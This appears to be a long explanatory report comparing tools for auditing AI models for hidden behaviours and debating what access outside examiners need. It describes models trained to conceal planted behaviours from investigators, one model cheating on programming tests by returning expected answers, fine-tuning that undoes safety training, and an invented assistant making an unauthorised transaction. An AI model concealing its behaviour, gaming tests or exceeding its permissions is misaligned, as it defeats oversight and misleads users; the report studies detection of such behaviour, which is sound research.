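| Gradient times input | Gradients | 0.487 | 0.342 |

The best tool and two of the three worst need only outputs, so knowing what access a tool needs would have helped little in predicting its score.

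The test favours B-ReX because Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues designed it to estimate responsibility, the same quantity they used as the ground truth. Shapley values divide up credit instead, so part of their distance from the ground truth comes from a different definition of importance.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, the source of the earlier example of user persona sampling, Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each version to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They also trained every version to avoid admitting its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger form of this training,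 which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 versions.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, working as an agent. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations and had an extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each target in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 runs.

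| Extra tool | Needs internals | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| None, only chat | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in bulk | No | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, in bulk | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in bulk | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the target model plain text to continue, without conversation formatting. In the bulk versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the investigator gets all the results at once. Petri is a separate program that holds its own conversations with the target, and the investigator can read summaries of the 50 most worrying ones.

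Five of the tools need internals: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and had the weaker concealment training, these tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On conversation-trained targets with the same concealment training, the average changed by less than one percentage point. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered success by 3.5 points on the document-trained targets and by 3.8 points on the conversation-trained ones.

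The success of the output-only tools also depended heavily on the target. Bulk text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group and in 82.6% on document-trained models with the stronger concealment training. This may be because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour writes similar ones when it continues plain text. On the hardest group, conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse.

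These averages hide large differences between behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with sparse autoencoders, because learned features for AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 each with bulk prefilling and bulk text completion.

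Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that need access to the model's internals helped. Bulk user persona sampling succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the models often claimed to work at Anthropic when writing as users. The investigator then checked how the models treated people from other companies.

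### When good evidence doesn't help

Some tools produced relevant evidence but didn't improve the investigator's results. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons, which apply to both kinds of tool.

- **The investigator didn't use the tool enough.** When it had text completion one prompt at a time, it never tried the tool in two thirds of runs. It also wasted prefilling on openings that the target would probably have written anyway. The bulk versions did much better largely because they took over the work of thinking up prompts.
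- **The tool distracted it.** Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Runs that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as runs with only chat.
- **It failed to form the right hypothesis.** One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoders showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

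Petri had a low average, but it helped with models that defer to users even when the users are wrong. The investigator identified these models in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 with chat. But with Petri the investigator found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without it. An investigator who could combine the two approaches would probably do better than with either alone.

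All this makes it hard to separate a tool's quality from the investigator's skill. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that packaging a tool well will matter less as agents improve. For the same three reasons, a tool's success in a demonstration, where someone already knows the answer, is weak evidence that it will help an investigator who doesn't.

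### Secrets that a model won't admit

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, reduced the investigator's part to a guess. They trained models to hold three kinds of secret:

- a secret word, which the model gives hints about but never states
- an instruction in a simple code, which the model follows without revealing it
- the user's gender, which the model's advice takes for granted although it denies knowing it

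A smaller language model then had to guess the secret from one exchange and the results of one tool. It was told what kind of secret to look for.

Information from the logit lens and sparse autoencoders generally improved the guesses when the exchange was an ordinary conversation. In a control test, the same kinds of information from the original models, which didn't have the secrets, brought almost no improvement, so the useful signal came from the trained models' internals. Lists of words helped more than descriptions of learned features, probably because each secret was a specific thing that a word could name.

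When the exchange was a direct attempt to extract the secret, output-only tools did best. Prefilling and user persona sampling led to correct guesses more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. Tools that read internals also helped with these two secrets, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without processing the secret, so its activations often contain no trace of it. Almost nothing worked on the secret word in this setting, because training had strongly suppressed that word. Combining prefilling with a request for the word in another language worked noticeably better.

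A tool that reads internal activations therefore also depends on good prompts, because a secret that a model has learned may not show up in its activations on every input. Similarly, network A's hidden values don't reveal its correction for two active inputs when only one is active.

### Traces of the planting

Planting a behaviour can leave marks that a naturally occurring behaviour wouldn't. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for them by running a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 unrelated web texts. At each of the first five tokens they computed

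d = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

They then translated d into words and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Its d translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web texts had nothing to do with cats. When they added d to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee.

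Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models, using up to five further queries to them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 queries. The agent given the results also identified most of the specific details for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

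Minder and colleagues treat this result mainly as a warning about the test, although it seems to clearly favour reading internals. They suspect the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can reduce its error by making baking-related words more likely in every context. When the researchers removed the component of the activations along d, the models predicted the fine-tuning texts worse, and two of the three models they tested predicted ordinary text better.

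The remedy, mixing in ordinary text, also fits this explanation. With equal amounts of ordinary text and planted documents, the agents' average grade no longer rose above the level for naming the general subject, though one small model also learned the planted facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem. In an earlier draft, they trained the secret-word and gender-assumption models without unrelated conversations, which made the tools that read internals unrealistically effective on the secret word. They later added ten times as much unrelated data. In *AuditBench*, the conversation-trained models saw as many general conversations as demonstrations, which may partly explain why tools that read internals helped less on them than on the document-trained models.

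Careless training can also make these tools look worse than they are. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule about whether to buy a car. That training had taught the models to answer only "yes" or "no" and had damaged their ability to hold a conversation. Wang, Bau and Wallace restored much of what the models had lost by retraining them with a method that compares preferred and rejected answers. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most.

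In another collection of 19 models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These are only correlations, but they make it risky to judge a tool on a damaged model. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend blending the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_trained

The planted behaviour is at full strength when q is 1 and absent when q is 0. At some value in between, the model may keep the behaviour while otherwise resembling an ordinary model.

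Even when behaviours are planted carefully, these experiments differ from real audits. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will also help with those that arise naturally.

### Two ways to read the same answers

Reader models use their own activations to analyse another model's text, so they can be compared with text-only methods that have the same access to that model. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a reader model and its sparse autoencoder with a method that uses language models only through their written answers. In that method, a language model lists the differences between two models' answers to each prompt, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis. Both methods used answers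 to the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations.

Kempf and colleagues then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. They measured each hypothesis's frequency, the share of prompts on which it applied to either answer, and its accuracy, the share of those cases in which it picked the right model. The two methods did about equally well on both measures, but they described the models' differences at different levels. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method reported that one used tables to organise information, while the reader model reported more vertical bars and hyphens. Both were right, since the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

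They also tested two models with planted behaviours. Both methods detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This hypothesis was always accurate when it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts. Only the language-model method detected that the model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

Cywiński and colleagues had trained the other model to assume its user was female. Both methods missed this and instead found side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never stated the assumption in response to their prompts. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

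That may be true, but Cywiński and colleagues had already uncovered the same kind of secret in more than 90% of cases by prefilling answers, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. Their guesser had a much easier task, because it knew that the secret was the user's gender and could have guessed correctly half the time by chance. It also saw answers to prompts chosen to draw out the secret. So the failure probably had more to do with the prompts and the open-ended question than with access.

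Jiang and colleagues had reported a better result for reader models. On average, their reader's hypotheses described bigger differences between models than hypotheses from language-model methods, which cost 2 to 8 times as much. They also added ten texts to 990 others to create unusual combinations of traits, such as Croatian text full of emojis. The reader model found these combinations, while a language model found them with the texts in some orders but not in others. In a simpler test, the reader's top features scored 0.75 out of 1 for recovering film genres and 0.8 for tones of voice. A feature that was only related to the right answer earned half a point.

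The two papers disagree partly because they measure different things. Jiang and colleagues measured how much more often one model shows a behaviour than the other. In terms of frequency f and accuracy a, this difference is

f·a − f·(1 − a) = f·(2a − 1)

A hypothesis that applies to every prompt and picks the right model 55% of the time scores 0.10, the same as one that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right. The second is far more useful for telling the models apart, so Kempf and colleagues report separately how often a hypothesis applies and how often it is right. They had also improved the language-model method and given the reader model the prompts as well as the answers, so neither method was quite the same as before.

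Their comparison doesn't undermine Jiang and colleagues' finding on cost. With a reader model, researchers can save the results and reuse them when they add another model to the comparison, while a language model has to process the answers again. The reader model still seems the better choice for comparing many models or searching a large dataset for an odd combination.

### Image classifiers

Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, describe what an image classifier has learned about a class using only its output probabilities. Their system searches for a description in words:

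1. A language model writes a short description of a picture.
2. An image generator draws it.
3. The classifier returns the probability that the drawing belongs to the chosen class.
4. Language models revise the description, making large or small changes depending on how high the probability is and whether it is rising.

The system keeps the words that produce the highest probabilities. Carnemolla and colleagues compared it with three tools that need the classifier's weights, using 30 classes and two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet50 and the transformer ViT. They scored how closely the words matched the class name and how well they matched real images of the class. Random words scored 0.03.

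| Tool | What it needs | Class name, ResNet50 | Class name, ViT | Images, ResNet50 | Images, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNBOX | Probabilities | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| CLIPDissect | Weights and images | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| WWW | Weights and images | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

UNBOX was second on ResNet50 and first on ViT for class names, but WWW matched the images better on both classifiers. The image test favoured CLIPDissect and WWW, because they had used the same images to find their words. However, these two tools describe single neurons, so Carnemolla and colleagues had to combine the labels of several neurons to describe a class, which UNBOX does directly.

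A tool can also match a class's name without finding what the classifier relies on. The Waterbirds dataset provides a better test because its creators pasted birds onto backgrounds so that a classifier would learn to rely on the scenery. UNBOX started from "a picture of a bird", captioned the generated images that the classifier was confident about, and found "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues used these words to sort the training images and retrained the classifier, which then reached 88.6% accuracy on the group it handled worst. This is competitive with methods that use the data or the model's internals to find the bias.

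Each step of the search takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so a search that uses all 1,000 permitted steps takes about four hours for a single class.

### Unequal effort

These experiments compare tools as particular teams built them, and the conditions favoured some tools over others. In *AuditBench*, the tools for sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles always returned results for the same 50 general prompts. The investigator couldn't run them on its own prompts, but it could give the bulk tools hints about what to try. If a model changes its behaviour only for researchers from Anthropic, its activations on those general prompts may well look normal. An investigator might have done better if it could read the model's activations during a conversation with such a researcher.

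Sheshadri and colleagues put considerable work into the tools that read internals. They filtered the learned features in several stages because the raw output was too long and noisy for the investigator to use, but they accept that more work would probably improve the results. So their comparison is good evidence about which of these tools to use today, but weaker evidence about what a model's internals could reveal.

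Knowing what to look for can matter more than access or the choice of tool. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict outcomes for stroke patients and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third's predictions jumped implausibly at some value, such as a certain age. GPT-6 Astra examined each model three times by sending it data for invented patients and reading the predictions, without being told that any flaws had been planted.

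It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each flaw always agreed, so it missed only one of the 24 flaws. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24. The script had a large advantage because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw, but its success shows that even a simple search can work when someone knows what to search for.

These flaws were also much easier to trigger than a secret loyalty. The smallest subgroup contained about 6% of the patients, so a random sample of 50 patients would include at least one member about 95% of the time. The changes were also large, usually multiplying or dividing the predicted odds by about 2.7.

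Access to weights made little difference in the one comparison that Liu and Yang made. GPT-6 Astra wrote formulas to imitate two unflawed neural networks, and they scored 0.951 when it had the weights and 0.947 when it didn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Liu and Yang didn't test whether the weights would help it find flaws.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these described real irregularities that were too small to count, but 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. Researchers can sort these reports in an experiment with planted flaws because they know the answer, but in a real audit someone has to check each one against the model.

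## What access outside examiners need

A developer can use any interpretability tool on its own model, but an outside examiner, such as a regulator or a hired auditor, can use only the tools that their access allows. An examiner who can only send queries cannot use probes, lenses or sparse autoencoders.

Examiners who cannot read a model's weights can partly make up for this by working on a different model whose weights they can read. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on open models, then tried them on the closed ones.

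Input data can be as hard to get as activations. Examiners know what queries they sent, but a tool like OoDAnalyzer also needs the training images, which white-box access doesn't always include. A scheme that records only whether a tool needs the model's internals can therefore make dataset tools look easier for outsiders to run than they are.

### The case that queries are not enough

As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside audits of the leading models had relied on queries and limited documentation. Casper and colleagues argue that this access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, partly because auditors can't try every input.

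An examiner who can only query a chatbot tests the model and any filters around it together. If the chatbot doesn't explain how to make a poison, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. In the second case, someone who steals the model and runs it without the filter might get the explanation. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

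White-box access reduces the computation needed to search for failures, because a single gradient calculation shows how every part of an input affects the output. An examiner who can only query the model can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one part of the input at a time, but for an image of 28 by 28 pixels this takes 785 runs of the model instead of one run forwards and one backwards.

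Gradient-based attacks have a smaller advantage on language models, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some query-based attacks are competitive. But gradient-based attacks often look like gibberish, so a person would be very unlikely to think of them.

White-box access, as Casper and colleagues define it, also lets examiners fine-tune the model. Training on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a language model's safety training, so examiners can use it to find dangerous abilities that the model's refusals had hidden. This test is especially relevant if the developer plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model.

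Casper and colleagues describe how interpretability tools could help an auditor who worries that a model panders to users by agreeing with their politics. No number of test conversations can rule this out. But if a classifier can't predict from the model's activations whether a user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably lacks the information it would need to treat the two groups differently.

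This reasoning is sound, but the test will probably rarely give that result. A capable model has to keep track of what users say about themselves, so a probe is likely to detect their politics in the activations whether or not the model panders to them. The auditor would then have to change those activations and see whether the answers change.

The tools that used only outputs did best in *AuditBench*, so white-box access doesn't guarantee a better audit with today's tools. But an examiner with white-box access can use the output-only tools too.

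### Records of how the developer built the model

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training and deployment records, mainly to help them decide what to investigate. If the people who rated a model's answers during training came from an unrepresentative group, auditors can test for that group's biases. If the developer shares its own test results, auditors can concentrate on what it didn't test. Access to the developer's code also saves time, because the settings for fine-tuning a large model can take weeks to get right.

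Access to the training data can help auditors trace a fault to its source. Researchers who inspected widely used public datasets found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked. Internal reports can also show whether a developer knew about a problem and how it responded, which auditors cannot learn from the model itself.

### Protecting developers' secrets

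Developers worry that auditors with this much access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards.

One technical safeguard is an interface that runs the auditor's analysis on the developer's servers and returns only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, because the auditor can use gradients and activations without being able to copy the weights. Alternatively, the developer can provide a mock model and data for the auditor to write tests with, which then run on the real model and data.

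It is difficult to decide which results are safe to return. Network A, the small network that computes "exclusive or", shows that hiding the weights may not protect them. Suppose an examiner can read the hidden unit h1 but not its weights, w1 and w2, or its bias, b. The unit's value is 1 when only x1 is on, 1 when only x2 is on, and 2 when both are on, so

- w1 + b = 1
- w2 + b = 1
- w1 + w2 + b = 2

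The only solution is w1 = 1, w2 = 1 and b = 0, so three readings are enough to work out the unit's weights and bias. However, Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of a model's weights is unlikely to be a serious risk. They therefore suggest a process in which developers can object to particular requests and someone else decides.

Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a precedent, with more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. The legal safeguards come mainly from financial auditing, where contracts and professional rules require confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly hire from one another.

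These are reasonable answers to the worry about leaks, although nobody has yet designed an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for every audit. Developers would still have other reasons to refuse. Casper and colleagues point out that an audit could reveal poor performance or careless risk management, and expose the company to lawsuits.

### The case for queries as a minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur compare four things a developer could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the structure of the untrained model, and the trained model. They conclude that an auditor needs at least black-box access to the trained model.

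Their main reason is that only the trained model is the system people will use. Many models that behave differently can come from the same data, procedure or structure, so inspecting those can raise suspicions but seldom settle them. For example, around 2017 one part of Facebook's News Feed algorithm gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who saw the weighting early might have asked Facebook to justify it, but couldn't have determined its effect from the procedure alone.

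Queries also let auditors test a system before anyone uses it. They can, for example, run a hiring tool on invented applicants, whereas records of past decisions cover only cases that have already come up. Because queries don't depend on the type of model, regulators can use the same audit for different companies and keep using it after a developer changes its model's architecture. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, which doesn't require the tester to inspect every component.

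They add that this kind of test works better on AI systems than on people. To audit a human hiring process in the same way, an employer would need to have its staff evaluate test applications, and the staff could lie about whom they would hire.

Cen and Alur go too far when they write that query results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. A developer could give auditors a more cautious version of the model than the one it sells. Cen and Alur leave such manipulation to future work, but it weakens their main reason for preferring queries, because an auditor has to know that the model being tested is the one in use.

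### What to require when full access is costly or refused

The two positions are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient. Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries can't reveal developers' intentions or show whether developers follow good practice. Casper and colleagues don't propose auditing a model without running it.

Researchers differ on what to require when full access is expensive or the developer won't grant it. Casper and colleagues want examiners to have more access when more scrutiny is desired. They worry that if regulators accept audits based on queries now, such audits will become the norm, and that weak audits will give the public false confidence. They cite Google, which argued while lobbying the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as auditing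 its inputs and outputs.

Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. Auditors have limited budgets and need procedures that work for many systems, and very broad access creates risks. Cen and Alur would decide how much access auditors need beyond queries by treating the audit as a statistical test of a particular claim.

Suppose a rule forbids a hiring tool from selecting men and women at rates more than 5 percentage points apart. The tool complies if

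g = |rate for men − rate for women| − 0.05

is zero or less. In a sample of 100 men and 100 women, the tool selects 30 men and 22 women. The gap is 8 points with a margin of error of about 12, so the true gap could be zero or far above 5.

This evidence is too weak to overturn the auditor's initial presumption, so the tool passes if the auditor presumes that it complies and fails if the auditor presumes that it doesn't. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women and the same rates, the margin of error would be about 1.2 points, and the tool would fail under either presumption.

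In this example, the auditor needs more data, not the model's weights. Cen and Alur reach a similar conclusion about New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law concerns differences in outcomes, so they see no clear need for more than black-box access if the auditor knows the applicants' characteristics.

The choice of presumption also affects what companies disclose. If the law presumes compliance, a company with something to hide benefits from releasing as little data as possible. Reversing the presumption requires the company to provide enough evidence to prove that it complies, so the regulator can deal with a refusal without forcing the company to grant access. But no company could currently prove some claims, such as that a large language model will never help anyone make a weapon.

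Much of the disagreement seems to arise because the papers consider different kinds of audit. Cen and Alur's main example is a law about selection rates, which auditors can measure well with queries. Casper and colleagues are more concerned with rare failures and hidden abilities in the most advanced models, which a long series of harmless answers does much less to rule out.

### Logs and tool calls

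Investigators who arrive after something has gone wrong may need records that neither queries nor weights can provide. Ali Dehghantanha and Sajad Homayoun, in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, define access by the records an investigator holds, whoever the investigator is. They put logs, prompts and records of tool calls in the middle, grey-box level. (A tool call is a request from an AI agent to use other software, for example to make a payment.)

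They illustrate the levels with an invented incident. A financial firm uses another company's language model as an assistant, which begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate:

| Investigator | Records | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that built the model | Weights and fine-tuning data, among others | Someone had tampered with the fine-tuning data | High |
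| The financial firm | Logs, prompts, stored documents, tool calls | A suspect document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the safety checks ran as configured | Medium |
| An outside regulator | Outputs, and whatever the firm provides | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its cause is unclear | Low |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose these confidence levels for their story, so the levels don't measure how well real investigations work. The example does show that different questions require different records. Examiners can learn from the firm's logs, but not from the weights, which document the assistant read before it recommended the product.

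The place of such logs in the scheme of input, intermediate and output data depends on whether we mean one run of the language model or the whole assistant:

| Record | One run of the model | The whole assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Client's message | Input | Input |
| Document the assistant looked up | Input | Intermediate |
| Tool call | Output | Intermediate |
| Result from the tool | Input to the next run | Intermediate |
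| Result of a safety check by other software | None of the three | Intermediate |
| Activations | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Reply to the client | Output | Output |

Most of these records are intermediate data for the assistant but input or output data for the model. The firm can therefore follow the assistant step by step and still be unable to use any tool that reads activations. An examiner with "grey-box" access, as Casper and colleagues use the term, may instead have some activations or token probabilities but no record of what the assistant did.

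Logs also differ from queries because they cover only what has already happened. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear. Activations disappear first, since the hardware may overwrite them before a request is finished. Logs last longer, but they exist only if someone has turned logging on. Weights and training data last longest, but they usually stay with the company that built the model. The people who first notice the harm therefore often can't get the evidence that would best explain it.

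Getting access to the weights later may not solve this, because the developer could have updated the model in the meantime. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record of the model version, settings and stored documents behind a particular behaviour. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but doesn't define such a mechanism.

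### Current rules and practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) addresses outside evaluation of the most advanced models in its Safety and Security chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant to only a small number of companies.

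Companies that sign up to the chapter must have independent external evaluators test their models, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company is exempt if it can't find qualified evaluators or can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, which are a weak basis for this judgement because models can give the same answers on a test but work differently inside.

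In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means in practice. An evaluator can't tell from that word alone whether they may read activations or only send prompts. Charnock and colleagues also write that evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time.

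In the United States, companies have pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Recent work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, shows how much the terms can vary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

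For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of its August 2026 report. They therefore assessed Anthropic's account of its models, without the tests of the models themselves that Cen and Alur consider the minimum. They called their review relatively lightweight and expected future engagements to have different terms. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but did neither.

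Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The reviewers had not had such access. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shares more with evaluators and lets them report their conclusions.

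Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). "Employee-like" access is hard to classify as black-box or white-box, because an employee may be able to read internal documents and question colleagues without permission to copy a model's weights.

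In November, METR published two results of a high-access assessment at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

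The other result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers advance faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Its evaluators had seen much more than the October reviewers, but readers had to take more of their reasoning on trust.
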